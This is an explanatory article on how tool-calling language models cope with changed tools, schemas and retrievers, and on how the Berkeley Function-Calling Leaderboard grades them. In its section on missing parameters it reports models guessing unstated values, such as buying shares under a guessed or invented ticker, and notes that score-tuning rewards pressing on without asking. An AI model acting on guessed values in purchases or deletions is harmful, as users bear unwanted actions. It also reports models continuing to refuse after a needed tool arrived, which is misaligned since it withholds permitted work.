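# How fine-tuned tool-calling models fail when tools, argument formats or retrieval sources change

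## What tool-calling models learn, and what can change after training

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a language model request operations from outside programs, called tools, such as a weather lookup, a database query or a hotel booking. The model receives a written declaration of the available tools. When a user's request needs one, the model writes a short structured text that names the tool and supplies its arguments, and ordinary software carries out the operation. Developers often fine-tune models for tool calling by training an existing model further on example calls or on its own graded attempts. After training ends, the tools' owners keep adding, removing and rewriting them. Whether a fine-tuned model still works after these changes depends partly on whether it learned to follow a declaration or picked up the habit of writing particular calls.

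### One call from start to finish

Take an invented tool, `get_tide_times`, that a harbour office offers to a chat assistant. Its tool schema, the text that declares it to the model, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_tide_times",
  "description": "Times of high and low water at a port on a given day.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "port": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the port"},
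      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Day, as YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["port", "date"]
  }
}
```

The assistant's software puts this schema into the prompt, together with the schemas of any other tools on offer. The whole list is the candidate set. Suppose a user asks when high water falls at Whitby on 12 December 2026. The model has to pick a tool from the candidate set, find a value for each argument in the request, and write a tool call:

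```json
{"name": "get_tide_times", "arguments": {"port": "Whitby", "date": "2026-12-12"}}
```

At this point the tide lookup has not run. Hugging Face's developer guide *Tool use* states that a model can only request a call. The developer's program has to parse the text, run the function and append the result to the conversation. Here the result might be `{"high": ["05:48", "18:07"]}`. The model then runs again on the longer conversation and answers the user in ordinary words.

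The library that the guide documents can build a schema automatically from a function's name, argument names, types and description, ignoring the code inside the function. So the model receives only a few lines of text about the tide service. A developer can rewrite that text without changing the service, or change the service and forget to update the text.

Many applications now get their tool schemas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server must return its current list of tools on request, and the standard allows that list to change. MCP requires a schema for a tool's inputs but not for its outputs, so the format of a result can change without any edit to the tool's declaration.

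A call can go wrong at several points, and an early mistake often shows up as a later one. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) splits the process into selecting a tool, interpreting its schema, filling in the arguments, and handling the result. It also measures success on the whole task. If the model selects the wrong tool and then fills in that tool's arguments, a grader sees wrong arguments, even though the first mistake was in the selection.

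### SFT, LoRA and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example calls. Each example contains a set of schemas, a request and the correct call. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or part of one) in that call more probable given everything before it. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers typically leave tool outputs out of the loss, the error measure that training reduces. The model needs to use these outputs, such as a tide table, but doesn't need to generate them.

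LoRA is a cheaper way to carry out the adjustment. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product it adds to W:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here r, the rank, is the narrow dimension of B and A, and α sets the scale of the addition. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 64, B and A together hold about 3% as many numbers as W. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared LoRA with training all the weights on four commercial tasks. Full training reached a slightly lower or equal loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of its improvement. For tool calls, LoRA may be the better choice. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, fine-tuned a model of 4 billion parameters both ways and found LoRA ahead on all three of their datasets,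 by 88.0% to 80.4% on the largest. They attributed this to LoRA preserving more of what the model could already do, though they tested only one model size.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the example call with a score. The model makes its own attempts, a program grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In GRPO, a common form of RL, the model makes several attempts at the same request, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Laskar and colleagues used groups of eight and a reward that gave 0.2 for a valid format, 0.3 for the right tool name and 0.5 for the arguments. Suppose six of eight attempts at the Whitby request get the full 1.0, while two name the right tool but get both arguments wrong and receive 0.5. The average is 0.875, so the six good attempts have an advantage of about +0.58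 and the two bad ones about −1.73. If all eight had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the request.

SFT and GRPO, as described so far, do not determine how the model arrives at the right call. If `get_tide_times` appears in every training prompt and every correct answer, a model can lower its loss by copying the name from the schema, or by storing the name in its weights and reproducing it whenever someone mentions tides. Both methods produce the same tokens, so they earn the same loss and the same reward. Their outputs differ only when the name changes. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, makes the same distinction, stating that using an unfamiliar tool requires understanding its documentation and that memorised call patterns do not help.

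### What can change

Changes of this sort are routine. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 historical versions. By the latest release, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the initial versions and deprecated another 22.1%. The most common changes in published packages were new descriptions and new tools, while servers on a large hosting platform tended towards parameter changes, perhaps because their operators wanted to avoid breaking a live service.

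To reason about such changes it helps to have a notation. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, write a tool's interface as

I = (d, s, C)

where d is the description, s the argument schema and C the candidate set. Given a user's request and its context x, a model M produces a call y = M(x, I). A change is an operator Δ that turns I into a new interface Δ(I), and it breaks down into three smaller edits:

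Δ = δ_c ∘ δ_s ∘ δ_d

The operator δ_d edits only the description, δ_s only the argument schema, and δ_c only the candidate set. The triple doesn't include the tool's name, and the simplest convention is to treat it as part of s. The table shows the main kinds of change applied to the tide tool.

| Change | The tide tool afterwards | Correct behaviour | Part of I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | `get_tide_times` is gone; `get_sea_temperature` remains | No call | C |
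| Distractor | `get_tide_height` appears beside it | The same call as before | C |
| Stale description | An old example in the text still mentions `harbour` | The same call as before | d |
| New tool name | `marine_query_7` | The same arguments under the new name | s |
| New argument name | `port` becomes `station` | The same value under the new key | s |
| Nesting | `port` and `date` move inside one object, `query` | The same values, one level deeper | s |
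| New result format | A Markdown table arrives in place of JSON | The same answer to the user | None |
| New retriever | A different shortlist of tools, or different documents | Depends on what the retriever returns | C or none |

Removing the correct tool differs from the other changes in the table because it leaves no correct call to make. It therefore falls outside Δ, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues restrict to edits that preserve the meaning of the correct call. To handle a removal, the model needs irrelevance detection, the ability to recognise that no candidate tool fits and to refrain from calling one. Adding a distractor tool leaves the correct call unchanged but makes a wrong call more likely. For example, `get_tide_height` shares most of its words with the tide tool, but it gives the depth of water at a stated hour and cannot answer the question about Whitby.

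The edits to s are mechanical, and a person with the new schema in view would hardly notice them. A model that has stored the old name will write a call that no program can run. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) classes a call to an unknown tool as a protocol error, a category that models are less likely to be able to correct than, say, a badly formed date. Grading needs care here too. If the examiner does not restate the correct call in the new names before scoring, a model that has adapted perfectly gets zero. (One common way of scoring, which the public Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard uses, is an AST check: a program parses the call into its name and arguments and compares them with a list of accepted answers.)

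Some changes fall outside I. The model receives a call's result only after it has written y, so a new result format can affect later calls and the final answer but not the first call. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who sort changes into query, action, observation and domain shifts, test new result formats by returning Markdown tables or raw text logs to a model trained on JSON results. They also alter the wrapper that all calls share, renaming the key `arguments` to `args` or `parameters`. This can break every call the model makes without changing any tool's schema.

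The retriever is the search component that selects which schemas or documents the model receives. A harbour office with a dozen tools does not need one, but a company with thousands cannot fit every schema into a prompt, so a retriever picks a shortlist for each request. Replacing this retriever changes C differently for each request. For example, the new retriever might rank `get_tide_height` first and leave out `get_tide_times`. The model should then make no call, but a grader that still requires a call to `get_tide_times` will count the retriever's miss as the model's error. In other systems, the retriever is a tool that searches documents, and replacing it changes the content and length of the results but leaves I unchanged.

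### Two baselines

If A(I) is a model's accuracy on a set of requests with the original interface, and A(Δ(I)) is its accuracy on the same requests after a change, the drop is A(I) − A(Δ(I)). Zheng and colleagues average this drop over three levels of severity. A positive drop for a fine-tuned model supports the claim that the model loses accuracy when its tools change. It doesn't show that fine-tuning made the model worse at handling the change, though people often infer this. Testing that stronger claim requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, under the same change.

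Some invented accuracies, in per cent, show how the two come apart:

| | Original interface | Changed interface |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 70 | 55 |
| After fine-tuning, case A | 90 | 65 |
| After fine-tuning, case B | 90 | 45 |

In case A, the fine-tuned model drops by 25 points when the interface changes, which is a real problem for anyone relying on its score of 90. The model is more sensitive to the change than it was before fine-tuning, when the drop was 15 points, but it still scores 10 points higher on the changed interface than it did then, so reverting would not help. In case B, the fine-tuned model drops by 45 points and ends up 10 points below the model its developers started from. If the change is permanent, they would do better to discard the fine-tuning.

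Both cases occur in practice. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on one set of schemas and tested it on rewritten schemas that allowed the same actions. After RL, it succeeded on 0.82 of tasks with the original schemas and 0.47 when the researchers merged all the tools in a domain into one. The untrained model fell further, from 0.77 to 0.36, so the RL model's drop should not be attributed to the training. SFT on the original schemas produced a case B. When the researchers grouped the tools by class, with one tool per class, the fine-tuned model scored 0.40, compared with 0.66 for the untrained model.

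A study that tests only finished models, without access to the versions before fine-tuning, can therefore measure a drop in performance but cannot show that fine-tuning caused it. The earlier version has usually been fine-tuned too, so "before fine-tuning" usually means before the latest round. In the experiments of Laskar and colleagues, Qwen3-4B produced the correct calls for 76.6% of one dataset's test requests before they trained it, because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions.

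### Recovery

When researchers try a remedy, whether new training data or a program that checks calls, the natural question is how much of the lost accuracy comes back. Recovery expresses this as a share:

recovery = (repaired − changed) / (original − changed)

All three terms are accuracies, and "repaired" is the accuracy under the change with the remedy in place. If a remedy raises case A from 65 to 85 on the changed interface, recovery is 20/25, or 0.8. A value of 0 means the remedy had no effect on that accuracy, and a negative value means it lowered it. The formula leaves out the remedy's effect on accuracy on the original interface. A retrained model that reaches 85 under the change but falls from 90 to 82 on the original interface still has a recovery of 0.8, so that loss needs a separate figure.

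Recovery can exceed 1 because a remedy may also fix errors that the change didn't cause. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a remedy that checks each call against the current schema and, if the call is invalid, returns the errors to the model for another try. On 300 dialogues, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.763 with the original interface, 0.713 after the description, schema and candidate set were all edited, and 0.813 with the remedy. Recovery is therefore 0.100/0.050, or 2.0. The paper's breakdown of its main run on those dialogues explains why it is so high. Of the 29 failed calls that the remedy corrected, 19 were for requests the model had handled properly before the change, and 10 were for requests it had already been getting wrong. A stricter measure includes only the 22 requests that the model got right before the change and wrong after it. The remedy corrected 19 of these, or 86%.

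The ratio is also unstable when the loss is small. On a 200-request test of GPT-4o-mini, the same team measured 0.865, 0.840 and 0.860, a net loss of five correct calls followed by a net gain of four. That gives a recovery of 0.8, but two more correct calls in the third measurement would have raised it to 1.2.

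## How the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard builds changed conditions into its tests

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a public benchmark that scores language models on writing tool calls. The Gorilla project at the University of California, Berkeley released it in February 2024 and has extended it three times since. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe their benchmark as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. Several of its categories change the conditions of a call by leaving out the tool a request needs, adding other tools alongside the needed one, or burying the useful part of a result in irrelevant data. Some of these categories alter tasks that also appear unaltered elsewhere in the benchmark, so readers can compute any drop in score. The others use new requests, so their scores have no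 baseline.

### Where the functions and requests come from

Experts put together the functions and requests in version 1 for the test. Most items have one request, one to four schemas, and a fixed set of accepted answers. Version 2, from August 2024, added "live" items, with functions and requests contributed by companies and open-source users. According to Gorilla, version 3 added multi-turn conversations in September 2024, and version 4 added web search, memory and format sensitivity in July 2025. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a separate program that runs the benchmark, lists 5,106 items in 22 categories, excluding format sensitivity.

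The live requests are much less uniform than the original ones. Among requests that no tool fits, the average length rises from 86 characters in the original set to 199 in the live set, and the maximum rises from 203 to 10,805.

The labels on the live items are also less certain. The dataset's description, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard* (2024), lists 1,037 live items with several candidate tools, 875 with no suitable tool, and 41 "relevance" items, where the model should make a call but there are too many possible correct calls to list. EvalScope's counts for version 4 are 1,053, 884 and 16. Both sets add up to 1,953, so the maintainers probably moved 25 relevance items, 16 to the first group and 9 to the second. If so, the correct behaviour on those nine items changed from making a call to making none.

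### The AST check on one schema

The first item in the irrelevance category is a request for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres. The model receives one schema, `determine_body_mass_index`, which requires a weight in kilograms and a height in metres. The correct response is to make no call, either by explaining that the tool doesn't fit or by returning an empty list. Because the request mentions a height, a model could wrongly copy that value and invent a weight.

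When a request does need a call, the AST check examines the model's call without running the function. Suppose, with the same schema, the user had asked for the body mass index of someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall, and the model wrote `determine_body_mass_index(weight=70, height=1.75)`. According to the *BFCL Practical Guide* (2026), an AI-generated guide to the benchmark's code, the checker parses the text into a name and a set of arguments, then compares the name with the expected one, treating a dot and an underscore as equivalent. It confirms that every required argument is present and that no argument falls outside the schema, then checks the types, accepting the whole number 70 where the schema asks for a decimal. Finally, it compares each value with the accepted answers, ignoring spaces and common punctuation in strings.

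A model that wrote `mass=70` would rightly fail, because the schema has no such argument and real software would reject the call too. But the check can also reject valid answers, and *Switchcraft* (2026) documents examples.

### No suitable tool, or several candidates

The irrelevance items are like an easy version of removing a tool. When the harbour office in the earlier example withdrew `get_tide_times`, the model still had `get_sea_temperature`, which covers the same subject, whereas a body-mass tool has little to do with triangles. The benchmark also has no version of the triangle item that includes a suitable tool, so the score can't be used to tell whether a model recognises a bad fit or is reluctant to call anything. A model that never called a tool would score 100% on irrelevance. It would fail the live relevance items, but there are only 16 of them, the checker accepts any relevant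 call whatever its arguments, and the overall score leaves them out.

The "multiple" category gives the model two to four schemas, only one of which the request needs. The model has to select the right tool and fill in its arguments correctly. The original data has 200 such items and the live data has 1,053. The other tools may be weak distractors. *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks* (2026) used a text-embedding model to measure how close each function description was to the request in 200 BFCL items, and the correct function tended to be closer than the others. A model can therefore often find the right tool by matching words, but a well-chosen distractor such as `get_tide_height` would defeat that strategy.

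The difference between a model's scores on single-tool items and "multiple" items reflects both the effect of distractors and how hard the requests are, because the two categories contain different requests.

### Grading a conversation by the state it leaves behind

In the multi-turn categories, the model works with eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account, travel booking and a car. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found from the checker's code that four categories share 200 underlying conversations and 128 functions. Each conversation has a scripted user and a reference list of calls for every turn.

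The checker keeps two copies of the services and runs the model's calls on one and the reference calls on the other. After each turn, the visible state of the two copies must match, and every result that the reference calls returned must appear somewhere among the model's results so far. A turn also fails if the reference includes a call and the model makes none, and one failed turn fails the whole conversation.

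This method accepts different sequences of calls that reach the same state, so it suits tasks that can be completed in several ways. A model can read the same inbox four times, or delete a file and recreate it, without losing credit. The method also detects some errors late. For example, the file system's current directory is part of its hidden state, so a move to the wrong directory goes unnoticed until a later call acts on the wrong file.

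The scripted user never answers questions, which puts cautious models at a disadvantage. In the base category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include an action that Kovalenko and Redchych class as destructive, such as deleting, sending or buying something, and none of those turns includes a confirmation. A model that stops to ask for confirmation fails because it has made no call.

### When the missing function is withheld and restored

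The missing-function category consists of the 200 base conversations with one or more functions that the task needs withheld. According to *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the function is absent from the start of the conversation until some turn k, and the request that needs it comes at turn k − 1. At turn k, the user's message is empty in the data, and the benchmark's software replaces it with a fixed message announcing that more functions are available. The model should then carry out the earlier request.

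Suppose that the withheld function is `mv`, which moves files:

| Turn | `mv` in the candidate set? | What the user sends | Reference behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before k − 1 | No | Requests that don't need `mv` | The usual calls |
| k − 1 | No | A request to move a file | No call |
| k | Yes | The fixed announcement | Call `mv` |
| After k | Yes | Further requests | The usual calls |

AISBench's *BFCL V3 Inferencer*, a port of the multi-turn loop, adds the missing function at the listed turn whatever the model has said, although the dataset's description suggests that the model receives it only after pointing out that it is missing. The code extends the tool list for models with a dedicated channel for tools and pastes the new schema into the announcement for the rest.

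The model never loses a tool it has already used in the conversation. The category tests whether the model can do without a tool it needs and then use it when it arrives, but the grading covers only the second part. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the checker skips any turn whose reference list is empty. Whether the model refuses, asks or guesses at turn k − 1, its response affects the verdict only through any changes it leaves in the services. The maintainers checked this turn for eight days in 2024, then removed the check, explaining that they would assess "whether the model can perform correctly once the missing information is provided".

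Removing a function also doesn't always make a task impossible. Without `mv`, a model can copy the file, check the copy and delete the original. Liu and Han replayed the state-changing attempts that seven models made while a function was missing, using only cases where the model had reached that turn in the expected state. For each model, between 14% and 24% of these attempts ended in the state the user wanted. Only 5 of the 343 attempts called the missing function by name, so the common error in this setting is to continue with the remaining tools, not to call an absent one.

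Chen and colleagues looked at what goes wrong after the function arrives. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open model from Google, passed 14% of the missing-function conversations with its reasoning mode off. It had usually declined correctly at turn k − 1 and often kept declining at turn k. When the researchers gave it a clean conversation history instead, continued refusals fell from ten to zero, which suggests that its earlier refusal, followed by a vague announcement, led it to keep declining. They treat this result as indicative only, because their runs were noisy. The score also fell from 14.0% to 9.5% when they replaced the announcement with the unfamiliar sentence "I adjusted things on my end". The category therefore partly measures whether a model can interpret one stock sentence.

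### Missing parameters, and what the score rewards

The missing-parameter category removes a value from the user's request but doesn't change the tools. In item 122, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the stock, so the model should ask which one. On the next turn, the scripted user supplies the ticker, AAPL, whether or not the model asked, and the reference answer is to place the order.

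Liu and Han examined how ten models handled this item. GPT-5.4 asked a clarifying question, placed the order on the next turn and passed. Qwen3.6-27B guessed AAPL and bought the shares at once. Its guess was correct and the state matched, but it failed because it had nothing left to do on the next turn and made no call. In a separate run, the researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions. It tried to buy "PROM", the simulator rejected the ticker, and the model went on to pass.

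Each item in both "missing" categories is a base conversation with one thing removed, so it can be compared directly with the original. Liu and Han compared 223 altered items in which the incomplete request called for a change to the services, such as an order or a file move, with the 151 complete conversations they came from. The last column gives the share of incomplete turns on which the model attempted no such change. All figures are percentages, except the drop, which is in percentage points.

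| Model | Passed, complete | Passed, something missing | Drop | Held back when something was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.5 | 58.7 | 18.8 | 56.5 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 66.9 | 52.0 | 14.9 | 59.2 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 62.9 | 50.7 | 12.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.6 | 52.5 | 5.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 52.3 | 47.1 | 5.2 | 66.8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 39.1 | 32.7 | 6.4 | 78.0 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 25.8 | 22.9 | 2.9 | 52.0 |

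The drops are approximate, because some complete conversations were used to make two altered items and others only one. They are also a poor guide to how well a model notices that something is missing. The model with the smallest drop, gemma-4-E4B-it, held back least often. It fails about three-quarters of the complete conversations, so its pass rate has little room to fall. GPT-5.4 held back most often, yet its pass rate is the second lowest in both columns.

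The instruction to act without asking raised GPT-5.4's official score by 13.5 and 16.0 points on the two "missing" categories, and by 23.5 points on complete conversations. On missing-parameter items, it also doubled the share of incomplete turns where the model attempted a change, from 11.4% to 22.8%. Most of the improvement in score came from conversations that the model had abandoned at some later turn without the instruction, so tuning a model to this score would mainly teach it to keep going. Liu and Han also verified errors in the answer key for 31 of the 800 items.

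### Long results and live web search

The long-context category changes what the tools return. It fills the simulated services with irrelevant objects, such as hundreds of files in one directory or thousands of booking records, but keeps the conversations the same. According to EvalScope, the user's side of a conversation averages 808 characters in both the base and the long-context category. The extra length reaches the model only through tool results. In the notation of the previous section, the interface I is unchanged, so a drop in score here does not measure how well a model reads new schemas.

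A failure on the long-context test may reflect the hardware. When Liu and Han ran gemma-4-31B-it with room for about 32,000 tokens, 38 of the 200 long-context conversations exceeded that limit before they ended. The benchmark counts each of these as a failure by the model.

The two web-search categories are the leaderboard's closest test of a changed retrieval source. Each has 100 questions that take several searches to answer. One asks for the richest billionaire, in April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The model has to identify the tea (Da Hong Pao), then the country (China), then the person. The first category returns search results with snippets, the short extracts usually shown under a link. The second omits the snippets, so the model has less information for deciding which page to open or whether to search again. The two sets have identical length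 statistics and probably contain the same questions. If they do, the difference between their scores reflects the missing snippets rather than a change in the questions. In EvalScope's sample run, qwen-plus answered seven of ten questions with snippets and four of ten without, but twenty answers are far too few to estimate the size of the effect.

The search engine can also vary. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the benchmark's software package, specifies the commercial service SerpAPI but identifies the function to edit to use another. The web also changes between runs, so web-search scores from different months or search services may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. The benchmark's answers can also be doubtful. In *bfcl v4 web search*, a copy of the dataset, the tea question's final answer is Zhang Yiming, but the answer to its last sub-question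 is Zhong Shanshan.

### Format sensitivity

Splunk's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning* reports that the format sensitivity test presents the same 200 tasks in 26 variations of the prompt. The variations include changes to the format in which the model must write its call (Python, JSON or XML) and to the format of the function documentation. Models did better when they returned calls in Python or JSON than in XML, and JSON documentation gave the best results. Splunk does not report how large the differences were.

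These variations are possible only when the tester controls the prompt. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes two ways BFCL can run a model. In prompt mode, the schemas go into the prompt as plain text, and a parser looks for calls in the model's reply. In native function-calling mode, the schemas go in a separate field, and the server converts them to the format the model expects. A model in native mode therefore usually receives the format its developers trained it on. The *BFCL Practical Guide* reports a 10–20% difference between the modes for the same model.

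Liu and Han cite work by Wenbo Wang in which changing only the serving adapter, the conversion software between the model and the benchmark, raised one model's score on BFCL version 4 from 0.00 to 0.96. A score near zero can mean that the model's calls were in a form the software did not parse.

### Weights and scores

In version 4 the overall score is a weighted average:

Overall = 0.4 × Agentic + 0.3 × Multi-turn + 0.1 × Live + 0.1 × Non-live + 0.1 × Irrelevance

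The agentic part covers web search and memory. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* gives this formula, and the *BFCL Practical Guide* reports the same weights from the source code, adding that format sensitivity does not count. The leaderboard's own figures confirm the formula. LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a tracker, copies the category scores from the official board as last updated on 12 April 2026:

| Model | Overall | Web search | Memory | Multi-turn | Live | Non-live | Irrelevance |
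|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 72.38 | 77.50 | 55.70 | 68.00 | 80.90 | 87.56 | 84.96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 69.57 | 82.50 | 53.98 | 58.87 | 78.46 | 88.27 | 79.43 |
| o3 | 63.05 | 50.50 | 51.83 | 62.25 | 73.21 | 81.94 | 83.98 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 59.06 | 66.50 | 29.03 | 50.63 | 78.68 | 81.60 | 87.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.87 | 75.50 | 45.81 | 28.12 | 70.39 | 81.85 | 79.42 |
| Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking | 51.40 | 21.50 | 36.77 | 51.12 | 79.42 | 81.58 | 83.09 |
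| Qwen3-32B | 48.71 | 21.50 | 26.67 | 47.87 | 82.01 | 88.77 | 76.37 |

GLM-4.6 averages 66.60 across web search and memory. Its weighted total is 0.4 × 66.60 + 0.3 × 68.00 + 0.1 × (80.90 + 87.56 + 84.96) = 72.38, which matches the published score. The same weights give a total within 0.01 of the published score for every other model in the table.

Changed tools count for little in the overall score. If the four multi-turn categories count equally, missing function contributes 7.5% of the total, and adding irrelevance brings the share for items that lack a needed tool to 17.5%. The categories where a model can succeed by reading one schema carefully also have little weight, and models differ less on them. In the table, non-live scores span about 7 points, compared with 40 for multi-turn and 61 for web search. According to Splunk, Claude Opus 4.5 leads the board with 77.47. It scores about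 89 on non-live items and 68.38 on multi-turn.

GPT-5.2 scores 75.50 on web search but only 28.12 on multi-turn, where Nanbeige4-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, scores 51.12. GPT-5.2 may be failing multi-turn conversations by asking questions or stopping, as its successor GPT-5.4 did, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Most available scores for models released since April 2026 come from the developers, who choose their own settings. Sarvam reports 62.4 for its 105-billion-parameter model, with three live items left out. InclusionAI reports 60.78 for LLaDA2.2-flash, which it ran inside the Claude Code agent software. Such scores are hard to compare with those on the leaderboard or with one another. Scores from incomplete runs are even harder to compare, because the official software counts every skipped category as zero when it computes the overall score.

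### When a score measures out-of-distribution ability

Whether a BFCL item is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data, which few developers publish. When the data is known, papers sometimes apply the label loosely. *HyFunc* (2026) used 11,300 requests from xLAM, a public collection of tool-calling examples, to prepare its system, and describes BFCL as "Out-of-Domain". BFCL's functions and requests do come from a different source, but its tasks are largely in-distribution, because the xLAM data also includes items with several candidate tools and items that need parallel calls, which are two of the main BFCL categories.

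Part of a gain in score can also come from format. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) found that in its JSON setup, the standard scorer rejects a call that puts the function's name under the key `function` instead of `name`, even when the arguments are correct. If a model makes this error, fine-tuning it on examples that use `name` would raise its score without improving its choice of tools.

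The multi-turn data is easier to misuse. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) used 150 multi-turn tasks for learning and held out 50 for the test. This split fairly measures improvement on the same services, but the benchmark has only eight services, so the held-out tasks involve the same kinds of tools as the learning tasks. A random split across categories would be worse, because it could put nearly identical conversations, such as base item 122 and missing-parameter item 122, in both the learning and test sets.

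In a better comparison, Chen and colleagues trained Nemotron-Super-120B, a large open model from Nvidia, on a version of the BFCL tasks set in home buying, with the same tool interfaces and turn structure. Its missing-function score on the real benchmark rose from 40.8% to 45.2%. Training on an independently designed hospital-ward task raised it from 42.5% to 47.5%. The second result is better evidence of transfer to unfamiliar tools because the training had less in common with the test, though both still involved a tool that is missing at first and added later. Scores for this model could vary by 3 to 5 points between repeated runs, which is about the size of both gains, although a second way of running the hospital-ward model gave the same 5-point difference.

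The questions and answers are also public, so they may have entered a model's training data, by accident or design. When Gorilla announced version 4, metrics for detecting this contamination were still planned work. A correct guess can look suspicious, but it doesn't prove contamination. Qwen3.6-27B and three versions of Tülu all guessed AAPL in the share-buying item. Liu and Han note that AAPL is the most frequent ticker in the answer keys, but it is also one of the best-known tickers, and they don't accuse any model of training on the test.

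Even a model that has never seen BFCL can already know how some of its functions work. The simulated file system's functions include `cd`, `mv`, `rm` and `mkdir`, which are standard Unix commands and common in language models' training data. A model may therefore call `mv` correctly from memory rather than by reading the schema, and none of the scored categories includes renamed functions that would distinguish the two.

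## Tests that change the tool list or its wording for a finished model

Researchers can test how a finished model handles changed tools without training anything. They record its calls with the original tools, change the tools' names or descriptions or the other tools in the list, and repeat the same requests. None of the Berkeley leaderboard's scored categories makes this comparison with new names or extra tools. The weights stay the same, so a lower score must come from the changed prompt, random variation between runs, or how the grader treats the new calls. In several of these tests, the grader accounts for a large part of the drop in score.

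### Adding related tools

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, started from 200 single-turn BFCL items with an average of 2.7 tools each. The tools in an item mostly had little to do with one another. In a deployed system, where a retriever picks the tools that best match a request, the right tool usually arrives with close relatives. The researchers generated such relatives in three steps:

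1. Llama3.1-70B wrote new requests that resembled the original but needed a different tool. For a request about the most points a player has scored in one NBA game, a new request asked for the longest winning streak in NBA history.
2. CodeLlama-13B wrote a schema for a tool that could serve each new request, copying the naming and style of the original. `basketball.most_points_single_game` gained neighbours such as `basketball.most_points_career`.
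3. A filter compared the text of each new schema with the original, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and removed any tool with a similarity above 0.8.

The filter is there because two tools can do the same job under different names. If CodeLlama had produced a second translation tool, a call to it would be correct, but the answer key would list only the original.

The candidate set grew to an average of 5.6 tools. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor graded the calls with BFCL's AST check. In a separate test, they kept the original tools and reworded the request. The figures are percentages of correct calls.

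| Model | Original | Related tools added | Request reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 96.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 96.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 95.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 94.5 | 90.5 | 78.5 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 94.5 | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 87.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 91.5 | 89.0 | 84.5 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 88.5 | 77.0 |

(The paper also tested Claude-3.5-Haiku, but its scores for that model duplicate GPT-4o-mini's and contradict the percentages printed beside them.)

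The added tools lowered accuracy by 1% to 8% of the original score. Qwen2.5-72B had a net loss of two correct calls out of 200, and Granite3.1-8B lost fifteen. Choosing the wrong tool made up half of Granite's errors, but Llama3.3-70B's most common error was making the wrong number of calls, typically two instead of one. For Qwen2.5-72B and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, 71% of the errors were wrong arguments to the right tool. These shares come from small numbers, since Qwen2.5-72B failed only seven items with the larger set. Models also got a few requests right with the larger set that they had failed with the original tools, so the net loss understates how many results changed.

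One of the paper's examples is the request "What is the ranking of Manchester United in Premier League?" The expected call is `sports_ranking("Manchester United", "premier league")`, which returns the club's position. With the larger candidate set, a model called `football_league.ranking("premier league")` instead, which returns the whole league table. The AST check rejects this call because the name is wrong, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor count it as a genuine failure of the model. That seems a little harsh, because the table includes Manchester United and an assistant that reads it could still answer the user, though with a longer prompt. The 0.8 filter is meant to catch tools that do the same job as the original, but it can miss a tool that does that job and more. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from substitutions that a user would never notice.

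### How much of a drop comes from the grading

Rewording the requests lowered the models' scores by 8% to 19% of the original, far more than adding tools did. The drop is surprising because one of the researchers read 50 of the reworded requests and found that none had changed in meaning.

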